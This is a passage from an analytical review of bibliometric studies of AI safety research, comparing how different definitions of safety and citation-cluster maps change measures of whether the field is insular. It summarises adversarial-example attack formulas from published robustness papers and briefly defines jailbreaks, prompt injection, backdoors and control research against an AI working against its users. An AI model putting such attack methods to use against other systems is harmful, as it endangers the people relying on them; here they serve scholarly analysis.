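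A motive rule fits the complaint that mainstream researchers ignore people who worry about advanced AI. However, this version excludes work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway, which is the kind they are most likely to cite. A low in-citation rate among the remaining papers would therefore be partly a result of the rule.

A membership rule counts a paper as a safety paper if a safety organisation employed one of its authors or helped fund the work. This is the right rule for testing whether the community is insular, and it can cover forum posts just as easily. However, it also includes research that has little to do with safety. For example, Riedel and Deibel's list of 17 safety organisations includes OpenAI and DeepMind, which publish many ordinary machine learning papers.

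In practice, a paper's motive is hard to separate from its link to a safety organisation. In the comments on the database, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that it included *AugMix*, a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, but left out Hendrycks's paper on common image corruptions from the same year, which had four times as many citations. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel agreed that the database favoured safety organisations, because asking them for lists was one of only two practical ways to find papers. He provisionally added the missing papers but considered Hendrycks's work borderline, and was inclined to drop it along with most of DeepMind's work on the same topics.

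Steinhardt's best argument concerned verification, which means proving that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's answer. Steinhardt thought that if a few people at MIRI had worked on verification and academics had ignored it, the MIRI papers would reliably have qualified for the database. In fact, academics took up the subject after two early papers showed promising ways forward, and the database left out one of them. Riedel answered that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either. That is consistent, but it means that the more widely mainstream researchers adopt a safety idea, the less likely later papers on it are to count as safety.

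Steinhardt proposed including early work that started an important and relevant line of research, such as the first papers on adversarial examples. This makes sense for a reading list, but it would introduce the opposite bias in a citation study, since papers chosen because many people built on them will have many outside citations.

### What two recent corpora contain

The AI Safety Research Tracker, an open dataset from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, labelling 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. Papers on reliability and explanation went into a separate class, as did papers on ethics and fairness. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026.

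The Tracker can also be used to compare the topic and membership rules. Its makers searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) did. A single paper moves the 2019 share by 11 percentage points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The makers also estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations.

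Still, the great majority of recent safety papers come from people with no visible tie to the organisations on the list. Papers on safety topics could therefore attract many mainstream citations while the community's own papers attract few.

Some of the community's most characteristic work hardly appears in the Tracker. It lists 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on control, which aims to limit the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its users, and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it. Researchers presumably publish most of their work on control and model organisms as preprints, workshop papers, reports or forum posts.

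A citation count based on these conferences would therefore describe the parts of AI safety closest to mainstream research, and would probably make the field look more open than it is. It couldn't test the complaint about venues, because every paper in the dataset appeared at a mainstream venue.

In Silva and Oduro's larger corpus, the share of safety papers grew by nearly the same amount, from 4.0% in 2024 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 4.2% to 6.1% in the Tracker. Papers on control and model organisms are just as rare there, with 2 and 3 respectively. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both projects used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts, with similar definitions of safety.

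Silva and Oduro used one model to pick out 3,172 possible safety papers, erring towards inclusion, and a second to score how central the safety concern was to each. They dropped the papers in which it was only a side note, which left 2,182. The score brings motive into a rule otherwise based on topic, and it is the study's least reliable label. On a sample of safety and ethics papers, a model from another company agreed with 85% of these labels, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. One of the researchers reviewed 34 disagreements and sided with the original label in 29.

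Silva and Oduro put adversarial robustness work on image classifiers under reliability, their separate category for work on narrow models. They count the same kind of work on large language models and agents as safety. They wanted to avoid counting general gains in reliability as safety research, but they acknowledge that older technical agendas treated robustness as safety.

This choice matters a great deal. Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition that included robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety to papers in their own corpus, and compared the labels:

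| Silva and Oduro's label | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Reliability | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Two studies of overlapping conferences disagree about nearly three-quarters of the papers that one of them classified as safety. The disagreement is not entirely about principle. Silva and Oduro say the papers they placed in general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

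Splitting adversarial robustness papers by type of model can also raise safety's out-citation rate. A paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, counts as safety, but the older papers on image classifiers whose methods it adapts count as mainstream machine learning. Each reference to them is therefore a citation out of safety. Under the broader definition, the same references would stay within safety.

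### Four papers on robustness and the reasons they give

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. In some of the first published examples, the altered photographs looked unchanged to a person, but the model labeled them as ostriches.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

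minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that, for every image tried in every network studied, a barely visible change could cause a misclassification. Random noise that made handwritten digits hard for people to read still left a network with 51% accuracy, whereas much fainter adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks.

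Szegedy and colleagues presented this as a discovery about how neural networks work and a possible way to improve them. Training a small network partly on altered images brought its error rate on new digits below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a standard technique. They did not give safety or security as a reason for the work.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the most harmful direction changes the total by

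change = ε × m × n

Take invented values of 0.007 for ε, 0.01 for m and 150,000 inputs, about as many as in a small colour photograph. The total changes by 10.5, although no single input has changed noticeably. The same reasoning gave Goodfellow and colleagues a fast recipe for adversarial examples:

altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the model's error, and the gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the error changes with each input. Because the method took little computation, they could train on adversarial examples in bulk. This training cut one digit-reading network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and also improved its accuracy on normal images. They claimed a better explanation and better training as benefits, and again did not mention danger.

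A security motive does appear in the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by observing that classifiers were entering "security-critical systems", and gave autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples. They described robust training as a contest:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

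For an image x with correct label y, the attacker picks the change δ, from an allowed set S, that makes the model's loss L as large as possible. The person training the model picks parameters θ that keep the average of these worst losses low. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the resulting model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack. The researchers acknowledged support from the US National Science Foundation, Google and a Sloan fellowship. Their 29 references cover neural networks, attacks, optimisation and statistics, and some date from the 1930s and 1940s.

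*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the paper that Steinhardt found missing from the database, studies robustness without an attacker. It tests classifiers on images degraded by snow, fog, blur and 12 other common problems, each at five levels of severity. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on these images, mainly because they were more accurate in general. The accuracy they lost when an image was corrupted had barely changed since 2012. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to show which classifiers are preferable in "safety-critical applications", and they thanked the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, for a grant.

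Neither Hendrycks and Dietterich nor Mądry and colleagues cite the 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, although one of its five problems is how systems can cope with conditions unlike their training data. Two reference lists are limited evidence, but they show that researchers can work on a safety topic, even with a safety funder's money, without citing the safety community's best-known paper on it.

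The following table applies four rules to these papers. The broad topic rule is the Observatory's, the narrow one is Silva and Oduro's, and the motive rule is Riedel and Deibel's. The membership rule includes a paper if one of the 17 listed organisations employed an author or funded the work at the time. "Borderline" is Riedel's verdict, and the other entries follow from the wording of the rules.

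| Paper | Stated reason | Broad topic | Narrow topic | Motive | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Understanding networks, better generalisation | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Explanation, better training | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Mądry and colleagues | Security | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Safety-critical applications | In | Out | Borderline | In |

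A looser motive rule that accepted any concern about harm from AI would include the papers by Mądry and colleagues and by Hendrycks and Dietterich. The two earliest papers would not qualify under any reasonable reading of their stated motives. Citations to those two are therefore poor evidence that mainstream researchers read safety-motivated work, though they may show interest in the topic.

The membership column also depends on dates. Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, who both worked on the 2013 paper, helped found OpenAI two years later. A rule based on authors' whole careers would include that paper.

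### What relabelling does to the measures

Suppose that one of the 2,000 safety papers in the invented corpus is a famous robustness paper, and that 5,000 mainstream papers cite it. If a researcher decides that it is really mainstream work, the number of citations from mainstream papers to safety papers falls from 14,400 to 9,400. Mainstream papers still make 720,000 references in total, so

mainstream citing safety = (9,400 / 720,000) / 4% ≈ 0.33

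in-citation rate = 9,400 / (9,000 + 9,400) ≈ 51%

Before the change, these figures were 0.5 and about 62%. The citations are the same, but mainstream authors now appear to cite safety papers at a third of the chance rate instead of half.

The calculation keeps the expected share at 4%, although there are now 1,999 safety papers, and ignores the relabelled paper's own 15 references. Neither simplification makes a visible difference. The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that no safety papers cite the famous paper. If 1,000 of them did, those references would now leave the field, so the out-citation rate would rise from 70% to 73% and the in-citation rate would be 54% instead of 51%. Safety authors would look slightly more interested in outside work, and mainstream authors less interested in safety.

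The example is also extreme for a closed corpus, because about one in ten mainstream papers would have to cite the same work. But the problem is real. Steinhardt noted that Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper would have topped the database's list of most-cited papers for 2019 by a wide margin. Riedel and Deibel themselves warn that borderline papers "have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts".

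Moving a whole literature has less predictable effects, because its papers also cite one another. Suppose the invented mainstream includes 1,000 robustness papers. Of their 15,000 references, 6,000 are to other robustness papers, 600 are to safety papers and the rest go elsewhere. They receive 1,500 citations from safety papers and 12,000 from other mainstream papers. The last column of the table shows the effect of reclassifying all 1,000 as safety papers.

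| Measure | Original labels | One famous paper moved out | 1,000 robustness papers moved in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of the corpus | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Out-citation rate | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| In-citation rate | 62% | 51% | 60% |
| Safety citing safety, observed-to-expected | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Mainstream citing safety, observed-to-expected | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 32 | 16 |

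Including the robustness papers slightly lowers both raw rates, largely because it makes the field bigger, so safety looks more closed. The measures that correct for size all show safety becoming more open because, in this example, mainstream authors cite robustness papers more readily than they cite other safety papers. With different invented numbers, the corrected measures could show safety becoming more closed.

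A citation count within either of the real corpora would miss most of this. Silva and Oduro's corpus begins in 2020, after all four robustness papers were published, so the count would exclude every reference to them. The Tracker begins in 2019, early enough to include only Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper. To capture how much later work draws on this literature, a study would need papers going back to at least 2013.

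Keeping robustness as a separate group would also help. A table of citations among safety, reliability and everything else would let readers draw the line where they prefer. Silva and Oduro already suggest that anyone who wants a broader definition of safety can add their reliability class to it.

The same papers could then also be labelled by membership in the safety community. The Tracker's 150 papers from 2026 with ties to safety organisations could be compared with the 804 without them, topic by topic. If the community is insular, its papers should cite one another more than the others do, and should get fewer mainstream citations than other papers on the same topic.

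## Where citation clusters place safety research

A researcher can group papers by their citations and then see which groups contain safety research, rather than starting from a definition of safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University runs a Map of Science that sorts most of the world's published research into clusters of papers that cite one another unusually often.

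### How the map sorts papers

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe how they built the original map. They merged four large databases and began with about 55 million articles that had at least one reference and one citation. An algorithm then searched the 1.4 billion citation links between these articles for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is roughly

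modularity = share of links inside clusters − share expected by chance

Rahkovsky and colleagues tuned the algorithm to produce clusters of several hundred papers and deleted any with fewer than 50. They assigned each leftover paper to the cluster it had the most links with. The finished map had 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million articles.

This map of citation clusters is only indirect evidence about citation flow. Its clusters are small by design, and nearly 2,000 of them consisted mostly of AI papers, so two AI topics will usually fall into different clusters even if their authors read each other's work closely. Many citations also cross cluster boundaries. As a quality check, Rahkovsky and colleagues looked at 1.6 million review articles, which they defined as articles with 100 to 1,000 references. On average, only about 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as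 the review.

Reviews range more widely than ordinary papers. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) report in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* that in similar maps, most papers are cited mostly from within their own cluster. A boundary between two clusters shows only that papers on each side tend to cite work from their own cluster, and the number of citations that cross it could still be large or small.

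The data behind the map could supply that number. To decide which clusters to draw close together, Rahkovsky and colleagues calculated

strength of A's tie to B = links between A and B / links between A and all other clusters

If cluster A has 10,000 citation links to other clusters and 500 of them are with cluster B, the strength of A's connection to B is 5%. The formula counts a citation from A to B the same as one from B to A, so the percentage doesn't show which cluster cites the other more.

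### Eight clusters on safety topics

In 2022 CSET published a study by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya that used the map to look for research on three AI safety topics, which they took from overviews of the field: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system learns its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of having a programmer specify it.

Each topic had its own keywords, such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" (which matches any ending) and "inverse reinforcement learning". The search also included some of the safety community's own terms, such as "corrigibility", "wireheading" and "AI alignment". It omitted "distributional shift", a standard safety topic, because researchers use the phrase in many areas of machine learning.

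In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent papers from each and dropped clusters on subjects such as spelling correction and health records, which left 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and discarded the clusters in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

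| Topic | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
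| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The estimates have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The study's main text and an appendix give different figures for two of the reward-learning clusters, and the difference is large for the bigger of the two. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance gives a total of 12,400 to 12,700 relevant papers. A third of them are in the cluster on adversarial examples. Under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition of safety, most of that cluster would probably count as reliability research.

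The most-cited works in these clusters come from ordinary machine learning and robotics. For robustness, they are the two early papers by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues, neither of which mentioned safety as a motive. For interpretability, the most cited by far is a 2014 paper on visualising what image-recognition networks detect. For reward learning, they are a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The technical clusters therefore do not look like the work of an isolated community, and many of the researchers in them may have had no contact with the safety community.

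Toner and Acharya were least sure about reward learning. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because goals are hard to specify, but much of the work in the reward learning clusters seemed to be for other purposes, such as making robots more responsive to their users. They called their decision to include learning from demonstrations "borderline". The data also predates the spread of reward learning from robotics to chatbots.

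The search method probably makes safety research look more separate than it was. A cluster qualified only if safety papers were concentrated in it, so the search missed safety papers scattered among mainstream ones. For example, Toner and Acharya note that reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning might fall into a general deep reinforcement learning cluster. The five clusters they discarded at the last step, on subjects including data visualisation and language processing, contained roughly 530 interpretability papers by their estimates. These papers may be the most closely tied to other research.

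The choice of keywords matters too, as Toner and Acharya acknowledge. Two other researchers, Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, searched a later version of the map for "trustworthy AI", using terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk. They found 18 clusters with 29,858 articles from the previous five years, according to *Who cares about trust?*, a post by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Privacy, explainability and robustness were especially common subjects. Their related keywords produced more than twice as many clusters as Toner and Acharya's, although the totals aren't directly comparable because the dates and thresholds differ.

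### Where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" landed

Toner and Acharya also found a cluster during their exploratory work that failed their test because fewer than half of its 1,268 papers were about AI. They described it in an appendix anyway because some of its works were clearly about AI safety. It included philosophical writing on AI risk and superintelligence, studies of public attitudes to AI, futurism, and a small amount of technical safety research. They judged 41% of the papers, about 520, relevant.

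Its four most-cited publications were, in order:

1. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book in which Ray Kurzweil predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence within a few decades. It led by a wide margin.
2. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the research agenda by Dario Amodei and others.
3. *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of AI far more intelligent than people.
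4. *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

*Concrete Problems* belongs with the technical clusters by subject, but its citation links place it beside books that many AI researchers regard with suspicion. Toner and Acharya describe it as written "by AI researchers for AI researchers", to turn philosophical worries into technical problems that people could work on. One of its five problems is safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without causing harm, and Toner and Acharya included that phrase among their keywords for robustness.

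Neither of the two later robustness papers discussed earlier cites *Concrete Problems*. The agenda may have failed to reach its intended readers, with people who wrote about AI risk in general citing it and those working on robustness or reward learning mostly ignoring it, but two papers are not enough to establish this.

The algorithm could have put the agenda in the AI risk cluster even if technical researchers had cited it heavily. If 1,000 papers cited it, with 200 in the AI risk cluster and 20 in each of 40 technical clusters, the AI risk cluster would have ten times as many links to the agenda as any other. The algorithm would then probably put the agenda there, even though 80% of its citations came from technical work. A paper that covers five separate problems is especially likely to have its citations scattered this way.

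The size of the cluster gives this second explanation some support. *Concrete Problems* has since collected about 5,000 citations. Even if every other paper in the cluster had cited it, they would account for only about a quarter of these. The comparison is loose, because the general literature on AI risk has also grown since then, and the other citations could have come from policy or philosophy papers elsewhere on the map. Sorting the citing papers by cluster could settle the matter.

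Why authors cite a work also affects which cluster it falls into. Toner and Acharya suspect that many authors cite *Mind Children* only for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that computers find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning. Those citations would affect the book's placement as much as any others, even though they have nothing to do with AI risk.

The study better supports the more general finding that, around 2021, "AI safety" covered at least two literatures with different sets of widely cited works. One consisted of technical research that had grown out of machine learning and robotics. The other, a general discussion of AI's future, was far smaller, with about 4% of the relevant papers in the nine clusters. This fits the suspicion that critics and defenders of the field are partly describing different bodies of work. But Toner and Acharya did not publish the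 number of citations between the clusters, so the study does not show how often the two literatures cited each other.

None of the technical clusters centred on the safety community's own vocabulary, although the search included it. The community may have published too few technical papers to form a cluster, or its papers may have been spread across other clusters. The search would have missed most of its forum posts anyway.

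### AI risk among other catastrophes

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found a similar general literature by another method in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched the OpenAlex index for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and grouped the 3,437 results by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many documents in the collection cite it. One cited by 100 documents adds a hundredth to the link between any two of them, and one cited by two adds a half.

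After removing irrelevant material, Jehn and colleagues were left with 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The cluster on artificial intelligence includes surveys of possible disasters, arguments that the danger is exaggerated, and work on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. It shares the most references with a cluster called "Foundations", which contains Bostrom's early papers on existential risk and other general works. Jehn and colleagues attribute the overlap to the fact that many early scholars of catastrophic risk were especially interested in advanced AI.

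Like Toner and Acharya's extra cluster, the result links general writing on AI risk to philosophy and futurism. However, the search included only documents that use one of the two phrases. This excluded nearly all of mainstream machine learning, so the AI cluster could not have appeared close to it. Bibliographic coupling is also less direct than counting citations, because two groups of authors can cite the same books without citing each other.

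About half of the documents found by the search had no connection to the main network. Some shared few references with the rest, and others had missing or faulty reference lists in OpenAlex. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk was among the unconnected documents, even though it is directly about AI safety. A well-known work can look isolated because its references are missing from an index or recorded incorrectly.

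### What the map shows now

The clusters in Toner and Acharya's study no longer exist. In August 2021, before the study came out, CSET added more data to the map and adopted a more stable clustering method, as CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* explains. For each old cluster, Toner and Acharya listed the closest match in the new version, which they considered fairly similar.

A more important change came in December 2025, when ETO announced in *Big changes to the Map of Science* that clusters would now reflect similar wording in titles and abstracts as well as citations, because the old method sometimes grouped papers on unrelated subjects. The new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones. They should be easier to browse, but they are weaker evidence about citation flow because two groups of researchers who use the same terms but don't cite each other could now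 share a cluster. *Concrete Problems*, for example, could move to a technical cluster without any new citations from technical researchers.

The current map has more than 91,000 clusters. Its safety filter selects those in which at least 10% of the past five years' articles are about AI safety, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the map. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* gives one relevant cluster, "Security and Safety of Language Models", a growth rating of 99.97, which places it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters in science. The cluster's title suggests that research on chatbot safety is close to computer security, much as work on adversarial examples was. The title is weak evidence, though, because a language model wrote it from keywords, fields and the titles of ten central papers.

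Before the change of method, the Observatory had also picked out some prominent safety clusters in *The state of global AI safety research*. Their themes were corrupted training data, fairness, explanation, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike the training data, all established topics in machine learning or AI ethics. The selection favoured large, fast-growing clusters and used a broad definition of safety, so it provides little information about smaller topics closer to the safety community's concerns.

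For each cluster, the current map also lists the other clusters that cite it most and those it cites most. These lists separate the two directions, so they come closer to measuring flow than anything in the 2022 study. One could use them to check whether technical safety clusters cite the general literature on AI risk, and whether clusters on language models or reinforcement learning cite either. However, the lists show only the strongest ties. The Observatory released a public dataset of its clusters in July 2026, but ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset describes no field for citations between clusters. Calculating a rate would still require going back to the papers' reference lists.

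## What has been counted in each direction

There is a fair amount of data on how many citations safety papers receive, and a little on who cites them. The best evidence on what safety papers cite comes from neighbouring topics.

### Average citations per article

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. These articles had received an average of 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The previous edition of the analysis gave averages of 33 and 16.

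Both sides of this comparison are broad. ETO trained a machine learning model to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety and warns that it sometimes picks up irrelevant articles. The comparison group includes much applied research. About 10% of English-language AI articles concern medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The figure of 16 is therefore not the average for a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, and safety articles could average more citations than AI articles as a whole but fewer than mainstream machine learning papers.

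Still, an average of 28 citations shows that safety work gets cited. It doesn't show who cites it, because a citation from another safety paper raises the average as much as one from a mainstream paper.

### A few articles hold most of the citations

The Research Almanac, ETO's dashboard of research statistics, now covers 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at a US organisation, and they average 48.1 citations. The figure of 28 was worldwide and for different years, so the difference doesn't show a rise.

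The Almanac also has a table of top-cited articles, which ETO defines as the 10% in each publication year with the most citations. The table includes 1,643 US articles, 30% of its total, which implies about 5,500 top-cited articles worldwide. The US has 11,829 safety articles overall, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Top-cited articles are therefore about a tenth of all safety articles, which is consistent with ETO's definition.

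The top-cited US articles average 235.3 citations, so their share of all citations to US safety articles is

(1,643 × 235.3) / (11,829 × 48.1) ≈ 386,600 / 569,000 ≈ 68%

About 14% of the articles therefore received about 68% of the citations, and the other 86% average 18 each. The 14% with the most citations regardless of year would have at least as large a share, because ETO ranks articles within each year and so includes some recent articles with fewer citations than older ones it leaves out.

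The same calculation for other countries gives similar results:

| Country | Safety articles | Average citations | Top-cited share of articles | Their share of citations | Average for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 14% | 68% | 18 |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 14% | 65% | 14 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 10% | 59% | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 13% | 63% | 16 |
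| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 4% | 54% | 6 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 14% | 66% | 16 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 19% | 72% | 18 |

Outside the top-cited group, articles from every country except India average between 14 and 18 citations. Most of the difference between countries such as the US and Germany comes from their top-cited articles. Citations can be even more concentrated within a single institution. At Carnegie Mellon, 126 of the 646 safety articles account for 79% of the citations.

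Citations are unevenly spread in every field, so this doesn't make safety research unusual. For comparison, ETO reports that top-cited US articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars, average 143 citations. The most-cited safety articles average more, but the two averages alone aren't enough to tell which field's citations are more unevenly spread.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six leading US universities. The companies' papers had far more citations on average, and the companies' lead in total citations was even greater in safety and reliability research. After allowing for topic, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. Some of the citations to company papers probably reflect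 interest in the companies' models rather than in safety.

A narrower definition of safety than ETO's might produce a very different average. An article with 20,000 citations adds less than half a citation to the average of a field with 45,000 articles, but 10 to the average of a field with 2,000.

### Who cites papers on language model safety

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined citations to a narrower group of papers, from November 2022 to November 2024. The papers dealt with jailbreaks, hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) and prompt injection (an attacker planting instructions in the text a model reads). Of these, 31 introduced benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and 382 did not.

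Excluding self-citations, the benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and the others 47.8. Yet the typical benchmark paper was cited at least as often as the typical paper in the other group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A minority of highly cited papers seems to have raised the other group's average, much as in ETO's data.

Chu and colleagues also counted the scientific fields of the citing papers. In both groups, papers had citations from more than four fields on average. Outside computer science, linguistics and engineering, the benchmark papers had citations from 17 fields, most often medicine, and the ordinary papers had citations from 20, most often law.

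That is decent evidence that work on language model safety reaches people outside AI. It is much less informative about mainstream machine learning, because computer science counts as one field. A jailbreak paper cited only by other jailbreak researchers and one cited throughout machine learning would get the same score. The 382 papers also came from curated lists of safety literature on GitHub, so they are probably better known than average.

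A count of citing fields can also be high when nearly all the citations come from one field, since a single citation from a law journal adds law to the count. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured reach and composition separately for 7,332 papers submitted to ICLR, using the 792,018 works that cited them. Reach is the proportion of papers with at least one citation from a given field, and composition is the share of a paper's citations that come from outside AI.

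Papers that came just before their topic grew rapidly had the widest reach, and 52% of them were cited at least once in healthcare research. Papers that came before an increase in citations between topics had a larger share of their citations from outside AI. So broad reach is common among influential AI papers in general, and the share of citations from outside AI is a better measure than reach for testing isolation.

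The study of benchmarks also bears on the claim that safety researchers lose readers by avoiding conferences. Chu and colleagues compared the 31 benchmark papers in three groups (leading conferences, other conferences, and workshops or preprints) and found no significant difference in citations per day. With so few papers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. In their survey of 42 researchers, 17 thought publication status affects a paper's influence and 21 thought it doesn't. Four said that blog posts from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic can greatly increase a paper's visibility.

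A paper that cites safety research may have little to do with safety. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment researchers mean by "values". They began with 576 papers citing four well-known alignment papers, three of them on training language models to be helpful or follow instructions. They discarded papers that used the term "value alignment" only in passing and kept 94 (16%). Limited time and money also influenced the size of the sample, so this percentage isn't a clean estimate of how many citing papers were relevant.

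### What neighbouring topics cite

No one seems to have published a count of the references in safety papers as a group. The 2026 conference tracker lists citation flow as possible future work, including whether papers with ties to safety organisations cite independent ones.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily in co-authorship, looking at the divide between safety and ethics. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits them with finding high "citation homophily", so their figure could be mistaken for a count of citations between AI safety and mainstream machine learning.

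*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) comes closest to measuring these citation flows. A reward model scores another model's outputs so that training can encourage the better ones. Evaluation metrics also score outputs, but usually to measure how well a system performs. Gehrmann suspected that researchers working on reward models and those working on metrics were solving the same problems separately.

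For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers on reward models and up to 300 on evaluation, and retrieved about 10,000 references per topic. A reference counted as reward-model research if the cited paper's title or abstract contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", and as evaluation research if it contained "metric" or "metrics". Almost 40% of the references in reward-model papers were to research on the same topic, as were 15–20% of those in evaluation papers. Fewer than 10% of the references in either group were to the other topic.

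On this evidence, reward-model researchers are not cut off from machine learning. More than 60% of their references are to work on other topics, and the works they cite appear mostly at machine learning conferences. The keywords probably exaggerate how much these researchers cite their own topic, because "reinforcement" and "policy" occur throughout ordinary reinforcement learning research. The 10% figure is harder to interpret because Gehrmann didn't compare it with an expected share. If evaluation papers are a small part of the literature, it could even be above chance.

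Gehrmann backed up the citation counts with an experiment on a reward-model benchmark, in which models had to pick which of two translations human raters preferred. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a 2022 evaluation metric far smaller than the language models previously tested on the benchmark. On translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi got 86% right, compared with 80% and 79% for the two best language models. On translations into German, it scored 68%, between those two models' scores of 61% and 69%, but it did clearly worse on translations from Chinese into English.

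The mixed result is still good support for the complaint about overlooked methods, because the benchmark paper concluded that hard cases needed more sophisticated techniques without trying an existing tool that handled some of them well.

Gehrmann's figures also help to interpret ETO's average. About 10,000 references from 300 papers is 33 per paper, and 40% of that is roughly 13 references to the paper's own topic. ETO's 45,000 safety articles had about 1.26 million citations in total. Suppose that those articles, plus another 15,000 published after 2023, each cited 13 of the 45,000. They would supply 780,000 citations, so

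minimum share from outside the field = 1 − 780,000 / 1,260,000 ≈ 38%

All the citations could come from safety articles only if each one cited 21 others in the set. That seems implausible for a field as varied as ETO's, where a paper on explaining medical predictions is unlikely to cite one on jailbreaks. The 38% is only a rough guide because it applies a figure for reward models to all of safety. It also can't show how many of the outside citations come from mainstream machine learning rather than medicine, law or other fields.

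### References to AI ethics

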